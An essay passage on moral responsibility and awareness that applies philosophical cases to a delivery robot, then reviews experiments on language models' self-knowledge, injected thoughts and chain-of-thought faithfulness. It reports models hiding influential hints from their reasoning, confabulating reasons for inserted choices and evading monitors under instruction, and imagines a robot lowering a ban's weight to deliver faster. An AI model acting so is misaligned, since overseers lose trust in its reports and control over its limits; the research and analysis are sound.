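The robot's accountability seems to depend on the options it believes it has. If the map wrongly showed the street as closed, the robot would have thought the arcade was the only way to deliver the parcel. We would blame it less, but it could still have waited or turned back, so it would be fully excused only if it had no idea that it could stop. In Frankfurt's case, Jones had no real alternative, because Black was waiting to make him act the same way if he decided otherwise. Jones did not know this, and he still seems responsible.

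Next, suppose the planner believed it was running a simulation while its commands went to real wheels. It would have compared the routes, foreseen a collision and chosen the arcade, believing that the pedestrians were not real. The robot would have the same excuse as a man who steers a real lorry while believing he is playing a driving game. This is an excellent excuse, unless he had grounds to suspect that the lorry was real.

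An agent who is unaware of an act's consequences can be to blame for the act without being to blame for the consequences. *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness* (Hatcher, 2022) borrows a case from the philosopher Neil Levy about a thief, whom Hatcher calls Zac, who takes a bag that he believes belongs to a poor widow. Hatcher adds that taking the bag signals a sniper to assassinate the mayor, which Zac does not know. Zac can be to blame for taking the bag but not for signalling the sniper. Likewise, a robot that expected every shopper to step aside might be to blame for entering a place from which it was barred but not for the pedestrian's fall.

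The widow turns out to be rich, and she had thrown the bag away. Zac has therefore robbed nobody, but he still seems blameworthy because he thought he was robbing a poor woman. He would seem so even if he didn't think robbing her was wrong. Similarly, if a robot knew people were walking in the arcade but had no record of the ban, we could accuse it of putting people in danger, though not of disobedience. If it had a record of the ban but no information about pedestrians, we could accuse it only of disobedience.

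Now suppose the robot was wrong about its reason. It entered the arcade because training had given it a preference for smooth floors, but its log recorded the three minutes as the reason. In one version of Hatcher's case, Zac is moved entirely by an unconscious wish to impress his dead father, who admired boldness. Zac is still to blame, because he knew about the widow. The robot's mistake about its motive would not excuse it either, but asking it why it acted would produce a false answer.

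The feeling of choosing is the kind of awareness that accountability can most easily do without. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to move a hand when they felt the urge, and to time the urge by noting the position of a fast-moving dot. The brain activity that precedes voluntary movement began about 350 milliseconds before the urge they reported. Many readers concluded that conscious decisions come too late to cause anything. Shepherd and Levy, in *Consciousness and Morality*, reply that responsibility depends on weighing reasons, which people usually do well before they move. A later experiment used brain activity to predict which of two buttons a person would press. The predictions came an average of seven seconds before the press and were about 60 per cent accurate. Shepherd and Levy point out that nobody could drive a car if people could not respond to anything in the seven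 seconds before they acted. The activity more likely reflects an inclination that the person can still overrule.

So lacking a sense of making up its mind would not make a robot any less blameworthy. The ability to feel other things, such as remorse, might still matter.

### The M'Naghten rule

Criminal law has its own minimum standard of awareness. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten shot and killed the private secretary of the British prime minister, and a jury acquitted him because he was insane. After a public outcry, the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. They answered that the law presumes an accused person is sane unless he shows that a defect of reason, caused by disease of the mind, kept him from knowing "the nature and quality of the act he was doing", or from knowing that it was wrong. This is probably the best-known test of the kind McCarthy thought close to his own criteria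 for free will.

Lawyers often illustrate the first part with a man who cuts a woman's throat believing he is slicing a loaf of bread. A robot that classified the pedestrian as a cardboard box would have a similar excuse.

Courts disagree about the second part. In England, "wrong" means against the law. A man named Windle killed his wife with aspirin and told the police he supposed they would hang him for it. In 1952 the appeal court held that he therefore knew his act was wrong. The same year, the High Court of Australia asked instead whether the accused knew the act was wrong by ordinary people's standards. A robot could pass the English test by looking up a list of offences. The Australian test seems to require some understanding of why people object to the act, and whether a machine could have that without feelings is a separate question.

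Neither part of the rule mentions the feelings of the accused. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point about criminal intent in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (Dennett, 1997), later published as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020). The essay is about HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills most of its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For most serious crimes the law requires a guilty mind, but it does not require the offender to feel guilt, remorse or any other emotion, so a lack of feeling does not excuse a murderer. Dennett thought that Spock, the supposedly unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, would meet the requirement through his purposes and beliefs alone.

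We can't use the M'Naghten rule to decide whether a robot qualifies as responsible, because the rule describes how a person can lose a status the law already presumes he has. An adult who knows what he is doing, and that it is wrong, is responsible partly because of everything else the presumption of sanity covers. Nobody presumes any of that about a delivery robot. The rule also leaves out self-control, and critics have long objected that a person may know an act is wrong but be unable to stop himself.

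### Levy's thesis and the sleepwalker

On 24 May 1987 a Canadian named Ken Parks got up from the couch, put on his shoes and jacket, and drove 23 kilometres to the home of his parents-in-law, where he strangled his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He later arrived at a police station with cuts on his hands. At his trial he said he had been sleepwalking. He and many of his relatives had a history of sleepwalking, he remembered only fragments of the night, and two recordings of his sleep were abnormal. His defence was automatism, which is different from insanity. The court acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal.

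Parks steered a car through streets, so his brain was processing a good deal of information about his surroundings. The question is why that was not enough to make him responsible. Levy's answer, in his 2014 book *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, is that a person must be conscious of the facts that give an act its moral significance. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, summarises the book, and we can set out its main argument in five steps:

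1. A person is responsible for an act only if it expresses his own values or, on the rival account, only if he controlled it by responding to reasons. Levy argues that his conclusion follows from either account.
2. For the act to express his values, or for him to have that control, he must be able to check the facts that make it good or bad against a broad range of his beliefs, values and goals.
3. He can do this only with information that his brain makes available to many of its systems at once. This step relies on the global workspace theory, in which the brain broadcasts some information widely and keeps the rest local.
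4. The information that the brain broadcasts is the information he is conscious of.
5. He is therefore responsible only if he is conscious of what he takes to be the facts that make the act good or bad.

Parks was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person, or that she was begging him to stop, and he could not weigh these facts against anything he cared about. Levy explains Parks's driving by action scripts, chains of learned movements in which each movement sets off the next, as when an experienced driver changes gear. People can do complicated things this way. A woman who had taken a sleeping pill got out of bed, logged on to her computer and sent three emails in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks, and had no memory of it afterwards. But scripts respond only to the signals a person has learned to build into them, so they can't adapt to most of what might matter.

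"Conscious" in the fourth step means roughly access consciousness. Levy requires that the person can retrieve the information easily, without special prompting, and that it is guiding what he does. None of the steps concerns what the information feels like. Access is therefore enough to meet Levy's condition, but not enough for responsibility. Levy believes that nobody is ever responsible for anything, because too much depends on luck.

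Two experiments illustrate how Levy's condition applies. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated. Whichever quality the man had, participants tended to rate it as more important for the job. Levy says they were conscious of the criterion they gave but not of the bias behind it, so they were not directly responsible for the sexism of the choice. In the other experiment, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Only 10 per cent of those told to hurry stopped to help, compared with 63 per cent of those with plenty of time. Levy's condition does not excuse the students who walked past, because although they may not have realised how much the hurry affected them, they knew they were passing someone who seemed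 to need help.

The third step is open to scientific dispute. Chandra Sripada argues that people have enough separate motivational systems to respond flexibly to reasons without bringing all the information together. Liad Mudrik and colleagues argue that unconscious processes can combine information too. Neither argument settles the matter for robots, because engineers can choose whether a machine shares a fact with all its subsystems. A robot would resemble Parks if it followed a learned routine through the arcade without checking the part of its software that stored the ban.

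For robots, the second step is more important. It assumes that the agent has values to check the facts against. A robot could send "pedestrians ahead" to all its subsystems, but if none of them gave any weight to pedestrians, the robot would have access to the fact and no values to check it against.

### Hatcher's argument from what persons are

Hatcher agrees with Levy that blame requires consciousness, but thinks Levy requires the wrong kind. Levy's definition requires the relevant fact to guide what the person does. When Zac takes the bag to impress his father, the widow's poverty does not motivate him and, if anything, makes taking the bag harder for him. Yet he is blameworthy because he knew she was poor and took it anyway.

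Hatcher proposes instead that a person can be blameworthy only for responding to a reason he is conscious of, whether he acts because of that reason or in spite of it. A reason here is a consideration that could motivate the person as his mind already is, and he is conscious of it if he can use it in deliberate reasoning. This fits the arcade case better than Levy's version does. The pedestrians were never the robot's reason for going in, so any complaint must be that it went in despite them. Hatcher does not say whether this kind of consciousness involves experience.

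The argument for this requirement has six premises:

1. An agent can be blameworthy only for a response to a reason that it represents at the time. This is a very weak condition, which even an automatic door might meet when it opens for someone.
2. Only persons can be blameworthy.
3. Chimpanzees also respond to reasons, for example when they detect a competitor's motives and attack, but they are not persons. Blame must therefore require a way of responding to reasons that only persons have.
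4. This way of responding must involve a way of representing reasons that only persons have.
5. What makes a being a person is its capacity to reason.
6. An agent therefore represents a reason in the way only persons can only if the reason is available for its reasoning, which is to say only if it is conscious of the reason.

The argument has an advantage over Levy's, because it would still give grounds for excusing Parks if the global workspace theory were wrong. Hatcher assumes the second and fifth premises without defending them. These premises do not rule out robots, since a machine that could reason in the relevant way would count as a person in this argument, whatever it was made of.

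The third premise looks weaker. If only persons can be blameworthy, that already explains why we don't blame chimpanzees, so blameworthy acts need not all be of a kind that only persons can perform. Similarly, only adults may vote, but that doesn't mean only adults can mark a ballot. An opponent could accept that a blameworthy agent must be able to reason and still hold that it sometimes deserves blame when a reason never enters its reasoning.

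### Blame and praise without awareness

George Sher is one such opponent. In his example, Alessandra leaves the family dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. A dispute about the children's behaviour takes hours to sort out, and she forgets the dog. Sher thinks she is blameworthy even though the dog never crossed her mind. In his view, she had all the evidence she needed, she fell short of what we can expect of a person in her position, and her lapse came from the attitudes and traits that make her who she is.

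A common reply is that Alessandra must have done something wrong earlier, perhaps by never training herself to be more attentive. Hatcher gives a better reply, which is that she can be to blame for an omission on the day itself. When she shut the car door, she was conscious that the dog was inside and that the day was hot. These were reasons to make sure she would remember the dog, but she did nothing to make sure of it.

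This reply works only if there was such a moment. In Angela Smith's example, someone forgets a friend's birthday, perhaps because she does not care enough about the friend. Hatcher imagines a neuroscientist who implants indifference in a victim, so that he no longer thinks of checking on friends. We would not blame the victim for his indifference, so we should not blame him for what he fails to think of because of it. Smith might resist the comparison, since most people's indifference has a less sinister origin and some of it comes from their own earlier choices. The comparison fits much better for a robot whose engineers decided what it would notice.

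The law sometimes punishes people for negligence, when they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. We could hold robots to a similar standard, but falling below it wouldn't be enough to make the delivery robot blameworthy, since a worn brake can also fall below a standard. On Sher's view, a lapse is blameworthy only if it comes from the agent's own attitudes and traits, and it isn't obvious that a robot with a bad pedestrian detector has any that contributed to its lapse. If the robot had read the ban in the morning, known that it tended to lose such information, and chosen not to keep a copy, its lapse would be more like Alessandra's.

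In Nomy Arpaly's best-known example, Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim, who has escaped from slavery, even though Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because Jim's humanity moves him, even if he doesn't recognise it as his reason. If she is right, people can presumably also act badly for reasons they are not conscious of.

Shepherd and Levy argue that a person who is not conscious of the morally important facts can't assess his act against his own values, so he has less control over it and it expresses less about him. Hatcher thinks Huck Finn is conscious of the reason for protecting Jim. Afterwards, Huck reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. He can't name what moved him, but he can reason with it, much as people can reason with a shade of colour they have no word for.

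Hatcher's reading of the passage is plausible. Whether or not it is right, Huck knows that he is helping Jim escape and that he could hand him over. He lacks the belief that he is doing right. The example is therefore mainly evidence against requiring that belief, and gives little support to holding a robot responsible when it has no idea what it is doing. Arpaly also thinks that responding to moral reasons takes concepts that animals lack. A dog that chews up a child's favourite toy dinosaur has no idea of "mine" or "favourite". Someone who wanted to praise a robot for braking whenever it detected a person would have to show that the robot grasped the relevant concepts better than the dog does.

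### Madva's case for experience

Levy separately argues that moral responsibility does not require experience, using philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that function exactly as people do but experience nothing. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, reconstructs the argument as follows. Zombies lack phenomenal consciousness, but they can do everything we can do. We can do whatever is sufficient for moral responsibility, such as weighing reasons and controlling ourselves. So zombies can do it too, and responsibility does not require phenomenal consciousness.

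Madva objects that saying zombies can do everything we can do assumes what Levy needs to prove. He relies on P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, which explained responsibility through the attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, that people take toward one another's good or ill will. Madva holds that part of having these attitudes is feeling something. A zombie can say "I'll never forgive you" without any resentment, and it does not care what anyone else feels. If taking part in this exchange of attitudes is essential to being a responsible agent, then we can do something important that zombies cannot.

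Madva offers two cases in support. Vera functions like everyone else, except that blame feels pleasant to her and praise stings. Madva thinks this makes her less responsible when she acts badly, though he admits that such a person is hard to imagine. Zed has short spells in which he carries on as normal but experiences nothing. During one of them, he tearfully tells a friend how deeply sorry he is. The friend later finds out that Zed felt nothing, and might well want to have the conversation again. Madva doubts that Zed apologised at all.

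Zed's case is persuasive about apologies, because we expect a person who apologises to feel sorry, but less so about other acts. If Zed had punched someone during a spell, knowing that the punch would hurt and that he had no excuse for it, few people would let him off because he felt nothing at the time. Going through the arcade is more like the punch than the apology.

Madva partly allows for this. He doubts that a person must have some particular feeling to deserve praise or blame for each act. His main claim is about what it takes to be a responsible agent at all. Zed qualifies because he can usually feel things, whereas a zombie never could. On this view, a robot that felt nothing would be excluded regardless of what it knew about the arcade.

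Madva admits that this rests on intuition, and says the same of Levy's side. It seems that Levy has not shown experience to be irrelevant and Madva has not shown it to be necessary. Even if Levy is right about zombies, his argument does not apply to most robots, because a zombie by definition has every ability that a person has and a delivery robot has very few of them. Levy, writing with Shepherd, also allows that experience may help people recognise moral reasons.

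### Beliefs about beliefs and desires about desires

Dennett proposed a different condition for moral responsibility, which he called higher-order intentionality. An agent must have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. He was happy to say that the chess computer Deep Blue had beliefs and desires, because crediting it with them lets us predict and explain its moves. He also thought that Deep Blue, rather than its designers, deserved the credit for beating the world champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. But he did not think this was enough for moral responsibility.

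Deep Blue avoided searching the same line of play twice, but only because its designers had built it that way. It couldn't notice, criticise or change the settings that governed its play. HAL seems able to do such things. It remarks that it has never seen anything quite like a certain fault, and that it can't put some odd stories about the mission out of its mind. Dennett argued that an agent acting in the wider world would need to watch for its own bad habits of thought, and that this would also make it self-critical and teachable. It could then deceive others and itself as well.

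Dennett's condition seems to conflict with Hatcher's, since Zac can be blameworthy without noticing his own belief about the widow. The two are compatible if Dennett's condition applies to the agent and Hatcher's to the act, so that Zac must be able to examine his beliefs but need not be doing so when he picks up the bag.

In a draft of *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) also considers whether HAL might be excused as a brainwashed person might be. His test is whether an agent can still think for itself after its training, meaning that new evidence and arguments can still change its mind. This test is more promising for robots than one based on where their goals came from, because a robot trained by a company could still pass it.

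In 1971, Frankfurt gave desires about desires a more exact role. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel their craving in order to understand them, without wanting to act on it. A second-order volition is a desire to be moved to act by a particular desire. Frankfurt thought that having second-order volitions is essential to being a person, and he called a being without them a wanton. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to act on a different desire. A wanton addict also craves the drug but does not care which of his desires he acts on, although he may be very clever about getting the drug.

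A robot does not have to be able to rewrite its own goals to be a person by Frankfurt's standard, and being able to do so is not enough to make it one. The unwilling addict is a person by that standard, although he cannot delete his craving. Training software can adjust a robot's goals without the robot representing them as goals, in which case the robot meets neither Frankfurt's condition nor Dennett's.

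A robot that inspects its goals and changes them on purpose is a harder case. Suppose it notices that the ban keeps slowing it down, and reduces the ban's weight so that its desire for speed will win next time. It has a belief about its own goals and a preference about which of them should move it, so it seems to meet both conditions. But it made the change only to deliver parcels faster, which makes it close to a wanton who can edit his own desires. The robot that knows its weakness for short cuts and asks the operator to lock the arcade gate is a more convincing example. It resembles the unwilling addict, even though it cannot rewrite its goals.

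Even this would not settle whether the robot's choices are its own. Beth approves of her implanted values too, and an engineer could install a preference about goals as easily as a goal. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt more generally that a second-order desire is just one more desire, and it is unclear why it should represent the agent any more than other desires do.

The ability to rewrite goals does affect which choice we should ask about. Suppose the robot itself lowered the weight of the ban the night before the accident, knowing that there would be people in the arcade and that it would now be more likely to drive among them. The decision it should answer for may be the one it made that night, even if by morning the ban had so little weight that the robot never considered it.

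## What experiments show about AI systems' knowledge of their own choices

If the delivery robot has a language model, it will probably give a fluent answer when the operator asks why it went through the arcade. Language models learn from text in which people often explain their choices, so a model could produce a plausible reason without any knowledge of how it chose. Researchers have begun to check how far such answers depend on what happened inside the model. People are a useful comparison because they are surprisingly bad at identifying the reasons for their own choices.

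### People who defend choices they did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

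Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time (46 of 354). Counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something raised the figure to 26 per cent at most. Participants noticed swaps slightly more often when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked. How similar the two faces were made no difference.

Participants explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the swapped face, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling, so they had retained something of their original choice. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. A later study, *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, reports evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they detect some swaps without mentioning them.

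Nobody would conclude that these people weren't responsible for their choices. When they pointed, they knew the options and knew they were choosing. A few seconds later, though, they didn't reliably know which option they had taken or why. The choice was also trivial, and people may keep better track of choices that could hurt somebody. Still, it would be unfair to hold a robot to account only if it could explain its reasons infallibly, since many people would fail the same test.

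### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Researchers can test a model's account of itself by giving the model a new tendency and seeing whether it can describe that tendency. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, training them further on new examples, until they tended either to take risks or to avoid them. The examples showed the behaviour without describing it. The models could then report the tendency with some accuracy, even when nothing in the conversation hinted at it.

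A word like "risk-seeking" is a rather coarse description. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character gave every attribute a random weight w between −100 and +100. With x standing for how much of an attribute an option has, the character chose the option with the higher score:

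score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never stated how heavily the characters weighed each attribute. The researchers had the models make 5,000 new choices and worked out from these what weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The models could not look back at their choices, and common sense would not help, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

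The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the reports were no better than guesses.

| Choices and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted weights, reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Implanted weights, after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Implanted weights, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
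| The model's existing weights, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's existing weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For the third row, the researchers trained the models on accurate reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The last two rows cover new characters whose weights nobody had implanted. Training on accurate reports helped there too, so the models had learned something more general than a list of answers. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

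This is the most direct evidence that a machine can know its reasons, at least in the sense of knowing which factors affect its choices and how much. But Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models found these weights by introspection. Training a model to favour high ceilings might also train it to describe itself as favouring high ceilings, and the same explanation fits Betley's results. The model would then know its general preferences as remembered facts, as a person might remember that he is impatient, and it could still be wrong about why it made a particular choice.

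This learned self-description would be good enough for some purposes. A delivery robot that knew it gave very little weight to bans could warn its operator before it reached the arcade. If it didn't, the operator would have grounds for complaint, however the robot had learned this about itself. But to answer for that particular trip, the robot would need to know what led to its choice that day. It is also unclear whether the preferences were the models' own. The models were reporting the tastes of Macbeth and Thor, and a novelist can report her characters' tastes without knowing much about herself.

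An agent that is aware of its choice also knows that it will do what it decides to do. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. A model might make these predictions by working out its response and then reporting the part that the question asks about. A robot could use this method to find out what it is going to do, but not why it is going to do it.

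### Noticing a planted thought

A convincing test of self-knowledge must ask for something that the model could not get from the text in front of it. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by the activity each one caused inside a model, then gave the model some labelled examples and asked it to sort new sentences. It did well, which seemed to show that it could sense its own activity. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that a simple classifier using only the words did as well or better. When they changed the grouping so that it no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

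Researchers can get round this problem by planting something inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, experimented on several versions of Anthropic's model Claude. As a model processes text, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey extracted the pattern of activations for a word such as "dust", much as Sofroniew and colleagues did for emotions. He told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered.

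A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, named it correctly, did both before the word had otherwise appeared in its answer, and wrote coherently. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials in which Lindsey injected nothing. To check whether the injected patterns simply made the model more inclined to say yes, he also injected them while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. It still answered no.

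In one failed trial, with the pattern for "ocean" in place, the model denied detecting any thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The word had affected what the model wrote, but the model could not report it. When the model succeeded, it often added details, such as that the thought felt like an intrusion. Lindsey warns that it may have made these up.

The 20 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 13 per cent for swapped photographs. Lindsey told the model what to look for, while the people choosing faces didn't expect a trick. The model also had to name the thought, whereas the people only had to object to the swap.

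Singh and colleagues think that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, "somebody altered my activations" and "I am in an odd state" were true in exactly the same trials, so his results don't show which of them the model was reporting. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain topic. They could not test Lindsey's version of Claude because Anthropic does not give outsiders the necessary access. Two openly available models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, roughly reproduced his results, detecting some injections and raising very few false alarms. But both also reported an injected thought when the researchers had only changed the prompt. When the models could choose between an altered prompt, an altered state and neither, Llama did little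 better than chance and Qwen mostly chose neither.

Some of Lindsey's own results fit this explanation. Strong patterns with no meaning led the model to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named followed no discernible rule. A general alarm alone would not explain why the model often named real words correctly, but a pattern for "dust" also pushes the model towards saying "dust", so the two effects together might produce a correct report. Lindsey anticipated part of this worry. He suspected that the model might claim to detect a thought only because doing so let it mention the word, so in one version he invited it to talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing. It still detected 18 per cent of the injections.

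Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models cannot introspect. They set a stricter standard than Lindsey did, requiring evidence that the model represents its own state as a state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number crossed a threshold could reliably detect injections, though not name them, without representing its own state in this way. Lindsey agrees that he has not directly shown such a representation.

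If a model can't report a planted word, we have less ground for trusting what it says about its reasons, which are harder to check because nobody planted them, although a planted word is not itself an option, a consequence or a reason. The information may also exist in the model without reaching its answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers injected a concept while a model read some text, stopped the injection, and then asked the model about it. The chance that the model would say yes rose only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection, which faded in later layers. Better prompts brought much more of this information into the answer. The result somewhat resembles the covert detection of swapped photographs, and it is a reason not to treat a machine's denial as proof of ignorance.

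### Whether a model treats a choice as its own

Developers can write the start of a model's answer for it, which allows an experiment much like the one with swapped photographs. Lindsey gave Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but he filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

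He then repeated the trial, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the original sentence, before the word appeared. The model then said more often that it had meant to say "bread", and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding a pattern for a different word did not have this effect, and neither did adding the "bread" pattern after the word had appeared. The model was apparently checking the word against its activity from before the word appeared, because the added pattern would not have changed its answer if it had judged only from the text.

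This is better evidence about choices than the planted thoughts are, because it bears on whether an agent can tell its own actions from those somebody else took in its name. It also shows how easily an experimenter can mislead the agent about this. If someone tampered with a robot's activations as well as its movements, the robot might sincerely take responsibility for an act that was not its own.

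Models also treat an answer differently when it is presented as their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models tend to keep an earlier answer when they can see it. This tendency disappeared in an experiment where the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model. The model changed its answer in 33.2 per cent of cases when it could see the earlier one and 31.3 per cent when it could not, which was not a significant difference. Because the model was told whose answer it was, it did not have to recognise its own work.

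A language model that says it has secretly picked a number may not have settled on one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) compares cases with and without a real secret choice. The models had nothing to retrieve later if no particular choice existed. When the researchers wrote one into the context, the models gave it about 99.9 per cent of their answer probability when asked for its position in the list. Asked for the value itself, both models were right in all 160 cases.

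So the models could remember a choice well once they had made it. An investigator should check whether the delivery robot had chosen a route that morning before asking which one it chose.

### Stated reasons and the reasons that change an answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Researchers call this text faithful when it matches the process that produced the answer. If the text is faithful, an investigator could read it to learn how the model reached its answer.

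In a common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably changed its answer, and its reasoning should mention the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They compared how often models switched to the hinted answer with how often they switched to answers that no hint had favoured. Models often used the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

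This test concerns awareness of reasons, but it cannot distinguish a model that does not know what swayed it from one that knows and leaves it out. The seminary students who hurried past a sick man might not have listed their hurry among their reasons either. The test also cannot assess a model that ignores the hint, because that model has nothing to disclose.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that contradict each other but argues for it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely. Plunkett and colleagues note that such tests measure whether a model volunteers its reasons. Holding an agent to account usually starts with a question, and a model might do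 better when asked directly about a particular factor.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* tested how a model explains its choices after the fact. The researchers picked one of the model's possible choices at random and inserted it into the conversation as the model's own. The model's later preference matched the inserted choice in about 99 per cent of cases, and its explanation fitted that choice. When the researchers had established both a choice and a reason for it beforehand, the model gave that reason. The model could evidently report an existing reason, but it could also produce one when none existed. Someone who heard only the explanation could not tell which it had done, just as with the people who praised a face they had rejected.

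Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how much an observer can learn from a model's written reasoning, which is slightly different from faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier tests, reports that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits an important factor. In September 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, and its documentation described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the models to try, and it found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions.

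None of this shows that Astra has less access to its reasons than older models do. A model that can keep a consideration out of its written reasoning on request may even have fairly good access to that consideration. But an investigator will learn less about why Astra acted from reading its written reasoning.

### Looking for what a model could report

Another approach is to look inside the model for information that is ready for it to use. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that they had found a set of representations in Claude that hold such information. They started from global workspace theory, which Levy also relies on in his argument about responsibility. They were looking for access consciousness in roughly Block's sense and took no position on experience.

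For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers looked for the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to find patterns that stand for a general readiness to say the word, not just its use in one sentence. They then watched which patterns became active while the model worked. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the patterns for "halfway" and "done" became active, although neither word was in the question or the answer.

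This set of patterns makes up only a small part of the model's activity, but the model seems to depend on it for deliberate thinking. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the set, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. A report that draws on these patterns is less likely to be empty talk, because the same patterns take part in the reasoning it describes.

One of their experiments bears on awareness of wrongness, which the studies of weights and planted words do not address. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but they did not train its behaviour on the task itself. Afterwards it behaved better even when nobody interrupted, and patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honest" were active as it worked. Removing these patterns undid most of the improvement.

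So something like a moral consideration can be part of a machine's reasoning and affect what it does. It is less certain whether the model understood that an act was wrong. The pattern for "honest" might cue a certain style of behaviour, as the word "formal" would. But a learned self-description doesn't explain this result well, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the patterns directly.

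Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only ideas that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and that it captures the workspace approximately. They also say that the model lacks several features of the brain's workspace, such as the loops that send information back to earlier stages. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache wrote a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it is not an independent replication by another laboratory.

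### From a language model to a robot

All these experiments used language models that were not controlling a robot. Some of the results should still apply if a single network both drives the robot and answers questions about the driving, because in Plunkett's study the same model made the choices and reported the weights. Many robots may not work like that. If one program plans the delivery robot's route and a separate language model talks to the public, the language model has no inside knowledge of the planner. It might read the planner's log and give a true account, but it would then be answering for the robot in the same way as the engineer who reads the log.

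Engineers can partly fix this by giving the part of the robot that speaks access to the part that decides, as McCarthy expected them to. If the planner stores the weight of the ban as a number, the robot can look it up instead of introspecting. If a trained network does the planning, there may be no such number. Engineers could then use Plunkett's method by training fifty copies of the robot to give the ban different weights, working out each copy's real weight from the routes it took, and asking each copy how much weight it gives the ban.

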